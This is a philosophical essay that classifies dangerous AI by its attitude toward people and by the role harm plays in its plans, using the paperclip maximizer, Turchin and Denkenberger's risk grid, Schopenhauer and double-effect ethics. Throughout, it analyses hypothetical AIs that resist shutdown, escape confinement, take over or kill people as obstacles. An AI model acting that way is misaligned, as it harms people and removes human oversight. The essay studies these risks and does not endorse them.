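# Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence as a way to classify AI danger

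## Two questions to ask about an AI that harms people

Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence are three attitudes that a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could have toward people. A malicious AI wants people to fare badly as an end in itself. An indifferent AI gives no weight, or almost none, to how people fare as a final goal. An AI with misguided benevolence wants people to fare well but is wrong about what that means, whom it covers or how to bring it about. This classification, the attitude scheme, answers the question of what attitude an AI that harms people has toward them. The role scheme answers a second question, which is what part the harm plays in the AI's plan. The harm can be an end that the AI seeks, a means to something else, or a by-product that the AI foresees or ignores but doesn't want.

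The two questions are easy to confuse because, in human affairs, their answers often go together. A man who burns down his neighbor's house out of hatred does it to make the neighbor suffer. The answers are less reliably linked in machines, and many writers on AI risk answer one question while seeming to answer the other.

Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some definitions are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits misalignment to cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowingly" to cover any reason for the harm that lies in the system or its training. If an AI jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told the AI about the funeral, the paper classes the joke as a mistake because the cause lies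 outside the system. Both definitions concern whether an AI departs from its developers' intentions, and leave open its attitude toward people at large. An AI that faithfully carries out its developers' wish to kill is therefore not misaligned.

The harm at stake is usually human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilization's direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a somewhat weaker notion, loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control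 is.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants for what it leads to. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing taxes. People have no drive to file them, but they do it because failing to would bring trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. The paper defends two theses about such goals in machines. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. If both theses are true, an AI could have reasons to act against people without bearing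 them any ill will.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard illustration predates the two theses. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, a result nobody intended.

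The AI's stance toward people is clearly indifference. It values only paperclips for their own sake, so people's welfare matters to it only where it affects the supply of paperclips. Such a machine might still treat people well for years. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom allows that promoting human welfare could, in some situations, be the best way for an AI with an alien goal to achieve it. His example is an AI that calculates the decimals of pi. The same goal that led this AI to treat people well would lead it to kill them once it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

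A more modest target would not obviously help. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, as long as nothing else it could do would serve its goal better.

What part do people's deaths play in the plan? The answer depends on the version of the story. In the encyclopedia-style article *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the AI destroys humanity as a by-product of consuming resources that people need to survive. In other versions, the AI takes people apart for their atoms, so their destruction is a step in production and therefore a means. Bostrom's 2012 paper adds a different reason to kill people, which is that they might threaten the AI or its goals. Their deaths are then also a means, but to safety rather than raw material.

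So an AI with one final goal and one unchanging attitude can kill people either as a by-product or as a means, depending on its situation. Its goal rules out only harm as an end, because an AI that values only paperclips for their own sake cannot also value deaths that way.

### What existing lists of AI risks sort by

The three-way attitude scheme has no single founding text. Schopenhauer's three incentives of human action are a distant precursor in moral philosophy, and the role scheme resembles Tobias Baumann's typology of risks of future suffering. Many of the other parts appear in lists of AI risks. In the 2003 passage that made the paperclip example famous, Bostrom also warns of a "false utopia" that looks desirable but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing, and of a superintelligence that serves only a select group. The passage covers indifference and something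 close to misguided benevolence, but not an AI that hates people.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives a much fuller collection, with several dozen scenarios in which AI brings about human extinction or the end of civilization. Turchin and Denkenberger arrange the scenarios in a grid. The rows represent the AI's power, from narrow programs, through a "young" AI that improves itself and must still fight for its survival, to a mature AI that has taken over the Earth. The columns represent agency, meaning who or what causes the catastrophe, such as human error, human terror, bugs in the AI, or a bad relationship between AI and humans. They chose power because it correlates with time and so indicates how long people have to prepare, and agency because it indicates where to aim prevention.

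The three columns for the relationship between AI and humans look a lot like the attitude scheme. For mature AI, the "non-aligned" column has the paperclip maximizer, and the "wrongly aligned" column has the smile maximizer, which is told to maximize happiness and tiles the universe with smiley faces. The column for AI aligned with malevolent humans has "Evil AI". Later chapters cover mature AIs under their own headings. The table lists the columns and chapters, with the answer, if any, that each label gives to the two questions.

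| Entry in Turchin and Denkenberger | Attitude toward people | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Column: non-aligned AI | Indifference, in the main example | Open |
| Column: wrongly aligned AI | Misguided benevolence, on its face | Open |
| Column: AI aligned with malevolent humans | The humans' malice; the AI's own stance is open | Open |
| Chapter: AI ignores humanity | Indifference | By-product at first |
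| Chapter: killing humans for resources | Open | Means |
| Chapter: AI that is programmed to be evil | Malice | End |
| Chapter: failures of benevolent AI | Misguided benevolence | Open |

The chapter on an AI that ignores humanity is the clearest example of the two questions being confused. The AI moves its activity into space and takes no action against people, but it may still harm them as a by-product. It might shade the Earth by building a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures its energy, or its starships might expose the planet to radioactive exhaust. Turchin and Denkenberger write that if people then tried to create a second AI or attack the sphere, the AI would "stop being indifferent and probably sterilize Earth". Under the attitude scheme, however, it would still be indifferent, because it would care as little about people as before. Their deaths would now be a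 means of protecting its engineering rather than a by-product of it. This is instrumental hostility, which means acting against people because they are in the way. The word "indifferent" obscures this hostility if it is also taken to mean "harmless unless you happen to be nearby".

"Killing humans for resources" has the opposite problem, because it gives the AI's purpose but not its attitude toward its victims. An indifferent AI might kill for resources, but so might a malicious one, since it needs materials too. (Turchin and Denkenberger think killing people for their atoms is less likely than earlier writers supposed, since an AI could have many reasons to keep people alive.) The grid's non-aligned column has several more entries of this kind, such as an AI that kills for world domination or one that stages a catastrophe to escape confinement. For an AI on the run, they list three reasons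 to kill everyone, none of which establishes how the AI regards people: to remove the danger that humans pose, to stop other teams from building rival AIs, and to make the world simpler for an AI that understands human psychology poorly.

The entries on evil AI differ in whether the malice belongs to the AI or to the people using it. One entry in the column for malevolent humans is a doomsday weapon for global blackmail, and an AI used this way could be entirely indifferent to the people it threatens. The chapter on AI "programmed to be evil" covers AI that is itself malicious, such as one that a hacker has given the goal of killing or torturing everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that such an AI is also perfectly aligned with its creator. However, they count only extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe and set aside risks of astronomical suffering. This probably undercounts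 malicious AI, because endless torture is the sort of outcome one would expect from malice in particular.

The chapter on benevolent AIs covers every kind of harm except harm for its own sake. An AI might kill everyone now because of a small probability of infinite suffering later, or because it believes in an afterlife and wants to send people to paradise. Death is a means in both cases, and some of the supposed beneficiaries are the people who die. Another AI might protect individuals while destroying the small groups they live in, and that harm looks more like a by-product.

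The chapter's emblematic example is the smile maximizer. Its makers want people to be happy, so they have it count smiles. It prints smiles across the universe and probably kills everyone in the process. Turchin and Denkenberger then refer the reader back to the chapter on AI that ignores humanity. This fits, because if the machine's final goal is printed smiles, only its makers were benevolent, and the machine is as indifferent to people as the paperclip maximizer.

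The list was meant to find neglected dangers and show where to aim prevention. Its headings were not meant to separate attitude from role, so none of this counts against it.

A taxonomy can also leave out both questions. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) classifies dangerous AIs by how and when they became dangerous. He distinguishes two stages, before and after deployment, and four causes: someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the environment, and the system's own self-modification. Two of his examples happen after deployment. In one, which he classes under purpose, a hacker flips a sign in a cancer-curing AI so that it tries to maximize cases of cancer. In the other, classed under environment, a cosmic ray flips the one bit responsible for an AI's friendliness. Yampolskiy argues that deliberately malevolent design deserves the most concern,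 partly because people who make an AI dangerous on purpose can also build in every other kind of fault.

These are facts about the AI's history, and they reveal little about what it wants. "On purpose" refers to a human's purpose. The cell for mistakes after deployment contains AIs that protect humanity like overly strict parents, AIs that seek computing power whatever the consequences, and AIs that kill people to protect themselves. Sorting by the AI's attitude would separate the strict parents from the other two. Sorting by the role of the harm could separate those two from each other, because an AI that kills in self-defense uses harm as a means, whereas one that grabs computing power may harm people only as a side effect.

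*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is more recent and comes closer to the role scheme, but doesn't match it. Its database held 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks by March 2026. It codes each risk by the entity that causes it, by timing and by intent, and counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A paperclip maximizer smart enough to convert the planet into paperclips would surely expect people to die. The repository would therefore classify its killing as intentional whether the deaths were a means or a by-product, just as it would for an AI whose only goal was to kill people.

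### What a classification should do

Three tests seem reasonable for both the attitude scheme and the role scheme: the classes should cover every case, each case should fall into only one class, and knowing the class should usefully change what the reader expects or would do. These tests are optional. ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, notes that only some theories of classification require exclusive and exhaustive classes, or a single criterion of division at a time. A checklist of dangers can do without them, since listing a danger twice does no great harm, although leaving one out might.

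Each of the two questions uses a single criterion, which matters because mixing criteria makes classes overlap. If "ignores humanity" and "kills for resources" are classes in the same list, the paperclip maximizer belongs in both, because the first describes its attitude and the second its method. Asking the questions separately removes that overlap, but others remain. Yampolskiy concedes that most of his problems fit several cells, and he files each where it is most likely to occur. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a decision tree that starts with whether anyone intended to kill, and it makes its classes exclusive by putting each scenario into the first one that fits.

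Broad coverage also has a drawback. Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies cover a lot by letting risks span several categories, while others stay compact and leave things out. Their own causal scheme has an "Other" class for the responsible entity, used when a case is ambiguous or arises between humans and AI, and it contains 21% of the risks they coded. Such a class guarantees coverage but gives very little information about the risks in it.

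The attitude scheme looks most open to the criticism that it isn't useful. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because poorly specified objectives, human misuse and unsafe institutions can all cause catastrophe even if the machine is not malevolent. They are right that danger does not require hatred. But one of the questions they would rather ask is what objectives a system is pursuing. An attitude, in the sense used here, is a fact about a system's final goals, so asking about its objectives partly means asking about its attitude, and hatred is only one possible answer.

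Turchin and Denkenberger pose a harder challenge. They argue that a paperclip maximizer, a smile maximizer and a truly benevolent AI would behave in almost the same way early on, because each would need to survive and gain power before acting on its final goals. They add that a benevolent AI might choose a gentler route, but only if that did not put its eventual success at risk. If they are right, an observer would learn least from knowing an AI's attitude in the period when people could still intervene.

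## What it means for a machine to have an attitude toward people

Whether an AI's attitude is worth knowing depends on what it would mean for a machine to have one. A theory of human motives is a useful starting point. In *The Basis of Morality*, an 1840 essay published in English in 1903, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer traced every human action to three incentives. Egoism is the desire for one's own good, malice is the desire for another's misfortune, and compassion is the desire for another's good. Two of them can motivate the same act, and he thought that everyone has at least a trace of all three.

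In an 1840 essay, Schopenhauer distinguished egoism from malice by the part that harm plays in each. Egoism can lead to any crime, but the pain it causes others is only a means, whereas malice makes that pain an end in itself. The egoist's maxim, at its worst, is to help nobody and to injure anyone if there is something to gain by it, while the malicious person's is to injure everyone as much as possible. To show how far egoism can go, Schopenhauer wrote that many a man could kill another just to grease his boots with the victim's fat. Such a man, much like the paperclip maximizer, has nothing against his victim and would presumably leave him alone if he had another source of grease.

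Schopenhauer tied attitude to the role that harm plays, but he was less careful about harm that nobody wants for itself. In one sentence he calls the harm done by egoism both a means and something involved "only as an accident". A man who kills someone to grease his boots with the fat needs his victim dead, but illness downstream is only a side effect for a tanner who fouls a river. The double-effect tradition in ethics separates these cases, as the role scheme does.

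Egoism also differs slightly from indifference. Schopenhauer held that every action ultimately concerns a being that can fare well or badly, either the agent or someone else. Paperclips can't fare well or badly, so an AI that wants them for their own sake fits none of his three incentives. However, he also defined a being's good as whatever accords with its will, and by that definition the AI would be an egoist simply because it has a goal. The indifferent AI does share the egoist's view of everyone else. Hassan (2024), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, a study of Schopenhauer's account of malice, writes that the egoist sees another person as an obstacle or tool at worst, and "background clutter at best".

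The difference between egoism and indifference affects what one would try to fix. *Godseed* (2014), a paper on benevolent and malevolent AI, traces many evil acts to selfish thinking and suggests a "selfless" utility function, which scores outcomes by their benefit to the whole world. Schopenhauer would have disputed this explanation, because he thought malice did not benefit the self. Taking the self out of the goal is also not enough, because the paperclip maximizer is dangerous even though its goal never mentions the machine.

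In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that people care a great deal about whether others act toward them with good will, ill will or indifference. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help you, contemptuously ignoring you or wishing to injure you, but you will resent the last two in a way that you won't resent the first. These three attitudes are nearly the three classes of the attitude scheme. Strawson also held that you owe someone no gratitude for a benefit that was only an incidental consequence of a plan with a different aim. This seems the right view of Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, which treats people well only while doing so helps it calculate more decimals of pi.

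Strawson also described a way of viewing others without resentment, which he called the "objective attitude". People take it toward small children and those they see as deranged, whom they try to manage, cure or train. Many people would view an AI in the same way. The AI's own attitude would still matter, because the objective attitude includes taking precautions, and sensible precautions depend on what the other party wants.

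### Four readings of "attitude"

Schopenhauer and Strawson could use words like "malice" and "ill will" without defining them much because feelings, goals, reasons and habits usually occur together in people. An AI might have some of these without the others. Its "attitude toward people" could therefore mean at least four things: a feeling, the content of its final goals, what it treats as a reason, or a pattern of conduct.

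The most natural way to interpret an AI's "attitude" is as a feeling, but this is also the least suitable interpretation. Schopenhauer wrote that an egoist feels anger and hate toward whatever opposes his strivings, and tries to annihilate it. Such a man hates, but his aim is to remove an obstacle, so his hostility is instrumental. An AI might also set out to make people miserable and feel nothing at all. Feelings could still matter as causes. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states in AI systems, if they exist, will affect behavior whatever one concludes about the systems' moral status. Hassan suggests how feelings could lead to malice in people. Someone in pain may first lash out, or hurt others for relief, but this becomes malice only once the person wants their suffering for its own sake.

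Conduct has the advantage of being observable. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) use this reading in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* to measure whether language models display consideration for one another. But as Schopenhauer noted, experience shows only the act, not the incentive behind it. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) gives the example of a market game in which players have little opportunity to transfer anything to or from each other. Levine showed that the game has equilibria, or stable patterns of play, that stay the same however altruistic or spiteful the players are. Someone watching would see them act as purely selfish players would, and could learn nothing about their attitudes. If Turchin and Denkenberger are right that very different AIs would all begin by gathering power, people watching them do so would likewise learn little about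 the AIs' attitudes.

The reading in terms of reasons is harder to dismiss. Hassan describes egoists as people who give the interests of others no significant normative weight, so those interests hardly count as reasons for or against doing anything. But a person's welfare can count as a reason only because it serves another aim. For example, an AI with the goal of staying switched on has a reason not to upset whoever controls the switch. Excluding such cases requires counting only reasons that don't derive from a further aim, and these are very close to final goals.

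One difference remains in how rules are treated. In the model that Sienicki and Sienicki use, a hard constraint limits which plans a system may choose but doesn't change how it scores them. Imagine an AI that has a built-in rule against killing and otherwise cares only about paperclips. It treats killing someone as a decisive reason against a plan, so on the reading in terms of reasons it is not simply indifferent. Yet it gives no weight to how people fare, and would let them starve if the rule covered only killing. Calling this AI indifferent seems more useful, because people then know what to expect from it in cases the rule doesn't cover.

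The attitude scheme therefore has to be read in terms of final goals, and a thought experiment by Hassan shows how to test for them. In the Milgram experiment, an authority figure tells participants to give what they believe are increasingly painful electric shocks to a "learner" in another room. Hassan imagines an egoist and a malicious person who both obey, then find out that the learner was an actor and felt no pain. The malicious person would be very disappointed, and the egoist would have no reason to be. To apply the test to an AI without assuming it has feelings, one can ask whether it would regard its plan as having failed.

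Hassan argues that malice is distinct from egoism. Schopenhauer wrote in another book that malicious people try to relieve their own suffering by seeing others suffer, and Hassan reports that the philosopher Julian Young concluded from this that the malicious person is an unusual kind of egoist. Hassan replies by adapting Joseph Butler's argument about kindness. A person must already care about others to enjoy helping them, and must likewise already want others to suffer to enjoy hurting them.

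Developers often train AI systems with a reward, a numerical signal of success. If a system wants the reward itself and has found that hurting people increases it, the harm is a means to reward. The system is not malicious, and it would stop if it could get more reward some other way. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, training a system with reward does not show that it pursues reward once it is in use. The same training could in principle produce a malicious system, one that wants people to suffer and would go on hurting them with no reward at all.

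### The attitude scheme as a formula

Economists have a simple way to express how much one person cares about another. Levine gives each player in a game a coefficient between −1 and 1, which is the weight that the player puts on other players' payoffs compared with their own. A player with a coefficient above 0 is altruistic, one at 0 is selfish and one below 0 is spiteful. An adapted version for AI is:

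U(x) = g(x) + w·V(x)

Suppose an AI rates each plan x that it could carry out by the formula U(x) = g(x) + wV(x). U(x) is its overall rating, and g(x) covers everything it values apart from people, such as paperclips. V(x) is how well people would fare under the plan, as the AI sees it, and w is the weight it gives to that. The AI is malicious if w is below 0, indifferent if w is near 0, and benevolent if w is above 0. It is misguided if V(x) differs from W(x), which is how well people would actually fare.

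Suppose an AI wants to generate as much electricity as possible and has three plans. Plan A covers farmland with solar panels, which reduces the food supply. Plan B puts the panels in a desert, which generates less electricity but harms nobody. Plan C is the same as plan A, except that the AI also poisons some wells, which leaves it with slightly less electricity. The AI judges the effects on people correctly. The table gives invented values for each plan and the overall score at four weights.

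| Plan | g (electricity) | V (people's good) | U if w = −0.5 | U if w = 0 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: farmland | 100 | −10 | 105 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| B: desert | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C: farmland and poisoned wells | 99 | −50 | 124 | 99 | 74 | −1 |

The malicious AI chooses plan C, giving up a unit of electricity to hurt people. Levine found people behaving this way in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players often reject ungenerous offers even though this costs them money, and Levine attributes the rejections partly to spite.

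The indifferent AI chooses plan A. The AI with a weight of 0.5 also chooses it, even though it cares about people and knows the plan will hurt them. At that weight, the ten units of harm count as only five, which is less than the ten units of electricity the plan gains compared with the desert. The AI would switch to the desert only if its weight were above 1. If plan C were not available, the malicious AI would also choose plan A, so all three AIs would do the same thing despite their different attitudes.

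The example also shows that "near 0" is not a fixed range. An AI with a weight of 0.5 would turn down a plan that did ten units of harm for a gain of four, so whether it behaves like an indifferent AI depends on the sizes of the harm and the gain. The size of the weight also depends on the units, as Levine says of his own coefficient. Measuring people's good in units a tenth as large would make every value of V ten times bigger, and a weight a tenth the size would then lead to the same choices. The sign of the weight would not change, so the line between malice and benevolence is much sharper than the line between either of them and indifference.

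A single weight may also be too simple. Levine found that fixed weights did not fit the results of the ultimatum game, so he let the weight depend partly on how altruistic or spiteful a player believes the opponent to be. For example, a mildly altruistic player with a coefficient of 0.2 might believe that the opponent's coefficient is −0.8. If the opponent's coefficient counts half as much as the player's own, the resulting weight is (0.2 − 0.4)/1.5, or about −0.13, so the player would pay a little to hurt the opponent. An AI could work the same way and be benevolent toward people it considers friendly and malicious toward the rest. Its attitude toward people would then be a rule for assigning attitudes, and the scheme would have to classify the AI separately for each group.

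### Sign and accuracy

Levine's model can't represent misguided benevolence, although an AI could be wrong in several ways about what is good for someone. He equates each player's good with the money that the player receives, so an altruist in the model can't make that mistake.

A benevolent AI might use the wrong standard for what is good. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares an AI that maximizes the total welfare of the population with one that maximizes average welfare. The second would prefer a small population, and might pursue that by anything from birth control policies to killing people. An AI might also leave people out or misjudge what they want. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) defines kindness in a machine as a built-in motivation to maximize the reward of every individual it knows of. Such a machine would leave out anyone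 it doesn't know of, and it would have to estimate what others find rewarding because it can't observe this. An AI could also have the right standard and still predict the results of its actions badly.

W also poses a problem, because people disagree about what it is. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes several social welfare functions, formulas for scoring how good an outcome is for a whole society. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while a Rawlsian one looks only at the person who is worst off. The paper includes a warning that imposing a bad welfare function does harm even with the best intentions. But an AI that follows any of these functions exactly will look misguided to someone who prefers another. "Misguided" therefore needs a stated standard, or it should cover only errors nearly everyone would recognize, such as killing people to raise average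 welfare.

In the formula, the attitude scheme depends on the sign of w and on accuracy, which is how closely V follows W. Together, these two variables give four types.

| | V matches W | V departs from W |
|---|---|---|
| w above 0 | Benevolence that is right about people's good | Misguided benevolence |
| w below 0 | Malice that is right about what hurts people | Malice that is wrong about what hurts people |

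Accuracy hardly affects the choices of an indifferent AI, because the AI multiplies V by a number close to 0. The attitude scheme therefore uses two criteria, although it appeared to use only one. It separates malice, indifference and benevolence by the sign of that number, and then uses accuracy to pick out the dangerous cases of benevolence. Its classes still don't overlap, but it has no separate class for a hostile AI that is wrong about what hurts people.

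Hassan's malicious participant is a case of this fourth type, since he wants to cause pain and causes none. An AI's mistake might last longer. If it believed that idleness was the worst thing that could happen to people, it might do all their work for them out of spite. Its attitude would be malicious, but that label suggests much more suffering than it would probably cause. Omitting this type is understandable in a scheme for dangerous AI, where mistakes that turn good will into harm matter more than mistakes that make ill will less harmful.

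The AI with a weight of 0.5 in the electricity example also fits the classification badly. It isn't malicious or misguided. It knows what its plan will do to people, but it wants electricity more. That leaves indifference, which it fits only if 0.5 counts as near 0.

Opposite attitudes toward people can produce the same ratings, because w and V enter the formula only as a product. Suppose one AI knows what is good for people and wants the opposite, so that w is −1 and V equals W. Another wants people to fare well but believes that suffering is good for them, so that w is 1 and V equals −W. Both products are −W, so if the AIs also agree about everything else, they will rate every plan identically. Extreme misguided benevolence then looks exactly like malice to both observers and victims.

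These AIs could still differ in how they respond to learning that they are wrong. Strawson noted that someone who pleads "He didn't know" is asking the victim to accept that the injury was compatible with good will. The plea also implies that the person would have acted differently with better information. An AI that believes suffering is good for people might change its plans if someone convinced it otherwise, whereas a malicious AI has no such mistake to correct. But this holds only if the benevolent AI's idea of people's good is a belief that evidence can change. If its designers had fixed "people's good" to mean suffering, new evidence would make no difference, and there would be little reason to call the AI benevolent.

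### Does talk of hatred hide the mechanism?

Words such as "malice" and "ill will" may seem out of place in a discussion of machines. Sienicki and Sienicki object that describing AI in terms of desire, fear or resentment makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility, which hides its actual causes. In their view, these include instrumental goals such as staying in operation, which require neither hatred nor conscious intention.

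The objection is good if an attitude is a feeling. It is much weaker if an attitude is the content of a system's final goals, because a program that feels nothing can have a negative w. Sienicki and Sienicki's own model can include w. Its criterion, which they also call U, assigns a value to each possible course of events, and the model compares plans by their expected value under that criterion. Whether people's welfare enters the criterion, and with which sign, is a question about the mechanism.

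Some behavior would also be hard to explain without attitude. Suppose two AIs resist being switched off, one with a weight of 0 and the other with a weight of −0.5. Both could be resisting because staying on is useful. But that would not explain why the second kept hurting people who were no longer in its way after nobody could switch either AI off.

The vocabulary can still mislead. Someone who hears that an AI is malicious may look for signs of anger and feel reassured when there are none. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly warn that a lack of hostile emotions doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe.

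Their more serious challenge is that an AI may not have a stable objective. They distinguish the criterion developers use in training, the instructions a system receives in use, and whatever objective best describes its behavior, all of which can differ. If a system has no settled final goals, there is no value of w to find. Such a system is not indifferent, because indifference means having goals that give no weight to people's welfare. The attitude scheme applies only as far as goals help to explain what a system does. A system without goals can still cause serious harm, for instance by malfunctioning or by obeying a malicious user.

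## Harm as an end, a means or a by-product

An AI's attitude concerns its final goals, whereas the role of a harm concerns one particular plan. Philosophers worked out the differences between these roles largely in debates about the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes this as the view that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to that result. The entry credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defense as long as they don't intend to kill. The role scheme uses only the doctrine's distinction between means and side effects, not its moral claim, and adds harm that someone wants for its own sake.

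The usual example compares two pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians so that the enemy will lose the will to fight. The strategic bomber destroys a factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. To isolate the role of the deaths, suppose both raids kill the same number of people and both pilots are equally sure of this. Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake.

### Testing for the role of a harm

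Two thought experiments can show whether a harm was an end, a means or a by-product. The first removes the harm but keeps everything else the same, including whatever the harm would have led to. If the agent's final goal is then less fulfilled, the harm was an end. The second removes the harm and its consequences but keeps everything that led up to it. If the plan then fails because those consequences are missing, the harm was a means. If the agent loses nothing it wants in either case, the harm was a by-product.

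In the terror bomber's raid, the deaths are a means, because the raid would fail if nobody died and the enemy therefore fought on. They are not an end, because the pilot would have everything he wanted if the enemy lost the will to fight without anyone dying. In the strategic bomber's raid, the deaths are a by-product, because he would still achieve his aim of destroying the factory if nobody died.

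The test for whether a harm is a means works only if the events leading up to the harm stay fixed. If one imagines that the civilians survived because the bombs were duds, the strategic bomber's plan also fails, so the deaths wrongly look like a means. An agent's pleasure at a harm can also make a by-product look like a means. The strategic bomber may be glad to hear that many civilians died because the deaths are evidence that his bombs hit the factory.

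In Hassan's version of the Milgram experiment, the malicious participant is disappointed to learn that the "learner" felt no pain, but a terror bomber would also be disappointed to learn that everyone had survived. Disappointment reveals malice in the experiment only because nothing else the participants wanted depended on the pain.

One harm can also have two roles. If an AI kills someone both because it hates them and because they are blocking its way, the death is both an end and a means. A careful description of a plan therefore has to list every role that a harm plays in it.

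Explicit tests are useful because intuition is biased. The Stanford entry describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, a driver who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one seems merely to foresee that person's death. If the driver diverts it to spare a rare wildflower, people are more inclined to call the death intentional, although it is a by-product in both cases. People strongly disapprove of an AI that kills people, so readers of stories about one will probably see intention even where the deaths are a by-product.

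### What the plan strictly needs

The terror bomber could argue that the civilians' deaths are not, strictly speaking, a means. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) reports the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the enemy surrenders. The plan would work just as well if they hid in deep shelters and the enemy didn't find out. This is the problem of closeness, and it could leave almost no cases in the class of harm as a means, because hardly any plan requires a person's death as such.

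Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an example from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers behind him will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. They might say that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought this excuse was ridiculous but admitted that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to an agent's aim to count as part of that aim.

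The explorers' excuse also applies to an AI that takes people apart for their atoms. The AI needs the atoms, and its plan would work just as well if people could somehow live without them. In that version of the paperclip story, the deaths count as a means only if "means" includes harms very close to what the plan needs.

One reply is that killing the civilians and making them seem dead are the same event under two descriptions. McMahan answers that people can intend an event under one description without intending it under another. For example, a pilot who doesn't know his cousins are in the city may intend to bomb the civilians without intending to bomb his cousins. Another reply is that an agent intends any harm that is close enough to what the plan strictly needs. But suppose someone can stop an attacker only with a flamethrower. McMahan finds it plausible that the defender could intend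 only to stop the attacker while knowing the flames will kill him. If closeness makes the terror bomber's killing intentional, it seems to make this killing intentional too.

The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem with a definition that doesn't require the agent to intend the harm itself. In what he called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The terror bomber meets this definition because he intends his bombs to explode among the civilians.

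Fischer and colleagues argue that this rule misclassifies some cases. In one of their examples, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse. He knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to kill Sam. Getting Sam out of the library serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death, so Quinn's rule treats this as direct agency. Yet Jack gains nothing from the death and would have been just as happy if Sam had arrived safely.

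In another example, a terror bomber's plane creates an optical illusion as it turns toward a city, which convinces the enemy leaders that the city is gone. The bombs then drop automatically. The bomber doesn't need anything to happen to the civilians, so his agency is indirect, but Fischer and colleagues consider him no better than other terror bombers.

McMahan's own version of the rule covers cases where an agent strictly intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause them serious harm. The role scheme can use this as a wider definition of a means, which includes the killings by the terror bomber and the atom-collecting AI. It still leaves out the victims of the optical illusion plan, which is awkward for a moral doctrine but acceptable in a scheme that describes how plans work without assigning blame. Sam's case is a more serious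 problem, because the wider definition makes his death a means even though Jack's plan would have succeeded without it.

The Stanford entry concludes that no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged. The role scheme can work without a solution by recording both what a plan strictly needs to happen to people and what harm the agent expects to follow from that. In the case of the AI that collects atoms, the plan needs people's atoms to be removed, and the expected harm is their deaths.

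### Using people and getting rid of them

Quinn also divided harm as a means into two kinds (McMahan, 2018, *Nonresponsible Killers*). In opportunistic harm, which some philosophers call exploitative, the agent uses the victim and so benefits from the victim's presence. In eliminative harm, the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents.

McMahan imagines someone fleeing a murderer who has to cross a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. If he shakes the bridge to make her fall, he kills her eliminatively. If he runs across, foreseeing that this will shake her off but ready to jump over her if it doesn't, her death is a side effect. If he grabs her and uses her as a shield, he acts opportunistically. We can distinguish using someone from eliminating them by imagining that the victim had never been there. Without the hiker, the man who needs a shield would be worse off,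 while the man who shakes the bridge would be better off.

Eliminative and opportunistic harm are both means to an end, but the difference between them affects what happens to people. An AI that kills people because they might switch it off does eliminative harm. It gets nothing from the people themselves, and its plan would go at least as well on a planet without them. This is the instrumental hostility described earlier. An AI that used people as workers, hostages or experimental subjects would do opportunistic harm, and it would need at least some of them alive until they had served their purpose. Eliminative harm therefore leads more naturally to extinction, and opportunistic harm to long captivity.

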